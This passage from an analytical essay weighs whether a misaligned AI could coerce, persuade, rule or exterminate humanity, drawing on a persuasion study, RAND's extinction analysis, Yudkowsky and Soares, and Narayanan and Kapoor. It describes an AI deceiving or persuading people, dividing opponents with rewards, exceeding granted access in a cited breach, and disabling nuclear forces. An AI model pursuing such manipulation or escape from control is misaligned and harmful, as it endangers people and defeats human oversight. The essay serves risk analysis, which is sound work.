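A threat to everyone gives everyone a reason to resist, but an AI could try to divide its opponents by offering medicine, money or military help to those who cooperated, and rival governments might accept. It might also try to talk people into supporting it.

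The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, revised after a follow-up that September. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again.

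AI moved opinions about 13 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it.

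Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

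In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. So the AI also changed what people did, though little money was at stake.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable in a new test about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last, which matters because an AI could talk to the same people every day.

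The experiments suggest that an AI could weaken opposition to a policy or raise money while hiding what it was, but they do not show that it could recruit followers for an attack. The participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies or a popular charity. None of them had to risk prison, betray their country or obey an AI that had killed people. Rebel rulers need people to keep paying taxes and following orders for years, which demands much more of them than a lasting shift of 1.9 points on a policy question.

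### What an AI would need to rule

The rebels who won states had fighters, courts and tax collectors. Copies of an AI could do much of the office work of government, including keeping accounts, drafting rules and monitoring messages, but the AI would still need people or machines to guard buildings and arrest anyone who disobeyed.

An AI attacker would also have to keep itself running. Computers need electricity and cooling, and their parts wear out. Making replacements requires chip factories, which depend on specialised machines, pure chemicals and suppliers in many countries. If the AI caused those industries to collapse, it would have only the existing computers and spare parts to run on. In this respect it is more fragile than human rebels, who can survive in the hills with rifles and food from sympathetic villages.

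The simplest solution would be to keep people working. Salib and Goldstein use the economic concept of comparative advantage to explain why this might make sense even for an AI that could do every job better. Suppose one of its robots could spend an hour either repairing a server or making chips worth $500 to the AI. A person who took ten hours to repair the server at $20 an hour would cost $200, so the AI would gain by hiring the person.

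If the AI could build plenty of robots that cost $5 an hour to run, it would have no reason to hire anyone. It would then no longer depend on people, so it would lose its main reason to keep its promises to them. People who foresaw this would trust it less from the start.

Pimpale's standard for domination is easier to meet than governing every town. Under it, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. That would take fewer officials, but somebody would still have to find and close forbidden laboratories. The AI would also have to prevent retaliation, for example by disabling a country's nuclear forces before they could strike the data centres it ran on.

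### An AI that seeks no bargain

An AI that only wanted to get rid of people would not need to make credible threats. Three accounts published in 2025 differ widely on whether it could succeed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. It might do this without hating people, either to use their resources for something else or to stop them from building a rival. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* cites the book as describing a fast disaster, and thinks people could also lose power gradually.

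In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable still needs people at first. It releases a disease that causes cancer, and people give it more computing power because they need its treatments. Robots gradually take over people's work. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a real attack would happen. They compare it to a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with the armies, factories and power stations.

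RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate as methods an AI might use. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be harder than many people think. Even an extremely deadly disease would leave survivors, and isolated communities would try to keep it out.

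RAND concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to aim to do so, control important physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and keep operating without human maintenance. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND found extinction by AI alone unlikely at present, but thought that an AI with the wrong instructions and enough access could still cause great devastation.

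Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares depends on whether these requirements are separate obstacles. If an AI had an independent 30 percent chance of meeting each of the four, its chance of meeting them all would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. If a single cause, such as superintelligence, would let it meet all four together, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. RAND's list is not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

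Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control could kill people slowly. It could order some of them to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. This fits the historical pattern in which control came before mass killing. But extinction would then depend on a successful takeover, so everything that makes ruling difficult would also make extinction harder to cause.

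Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that the takeover would happen. They distinguish a system's capability from its power over the world. An AI may be able to design a factory, but it has no factory to run until somebody builds one and puts the AI in charge. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argues that even capable systems need people and institutions to make choices that give them real-world power. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends limiting each system's access, monitoring the system, installing fail-safes, and making society more resilient in case these measures fail.

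The Hugging Face breach is a problem for this view because the agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, but it also partly supports the view because they still depended on OpenAI's computers. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how people would stay in charge does not cover "superintelligent" AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument without showing that people could control such a system if it existed.

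| | Reach | Survival without people | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligent AI would find ways to get money, helpers and machines | It would use people until it could replace them | People can't stop methods they don't foresee |
| RAND | It would have to control physical systems and reach isolated survivors | A separate requirement, and a hard one | People would notice and react unless it deceived them |
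| Narayanan and Kapoor | Mostly what people and institutions allow | Hardly arises, since people stay in charge | Limited access, monitoring and resilience can contain failures |

RAND's conclusion is most useful for known weapons, because RAND considered what each would have to do, and less useful for weapons nobody has thought of. An AI that depends on data centres and human technicians would also destroy itself by killing everyone soon, which gives it a reason not to unless its goal doesn't require it to survive. An AI with enough robots would not face that limit, but nobody knows how long building them would take.

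The table below applies these judgements to an AI with roughly human ability or somewhat more. It assumes the coercing AI wants concessions and the eliminationist AI wants everyone dead.

| Limit | Coercing AI | Eliminationist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proving who is making the demand | Binds less: signatures help, but it must also show that it controls the weapon and its copies | Does not apply |
| Stating an acceptable demand | Binds less if its aim is limited; binds if its aim is open-ended | Does not apply |
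| Giving assurance | Binds, perhaps more than for a human group | Does not apply |
| Facing united resistance | Binds less: it can reward those who cooperate | Binds once people discover its aim |
| Running what it wins | Binds until robots can replace human workers | Binds if it needs to survive; otherwise does not apply |
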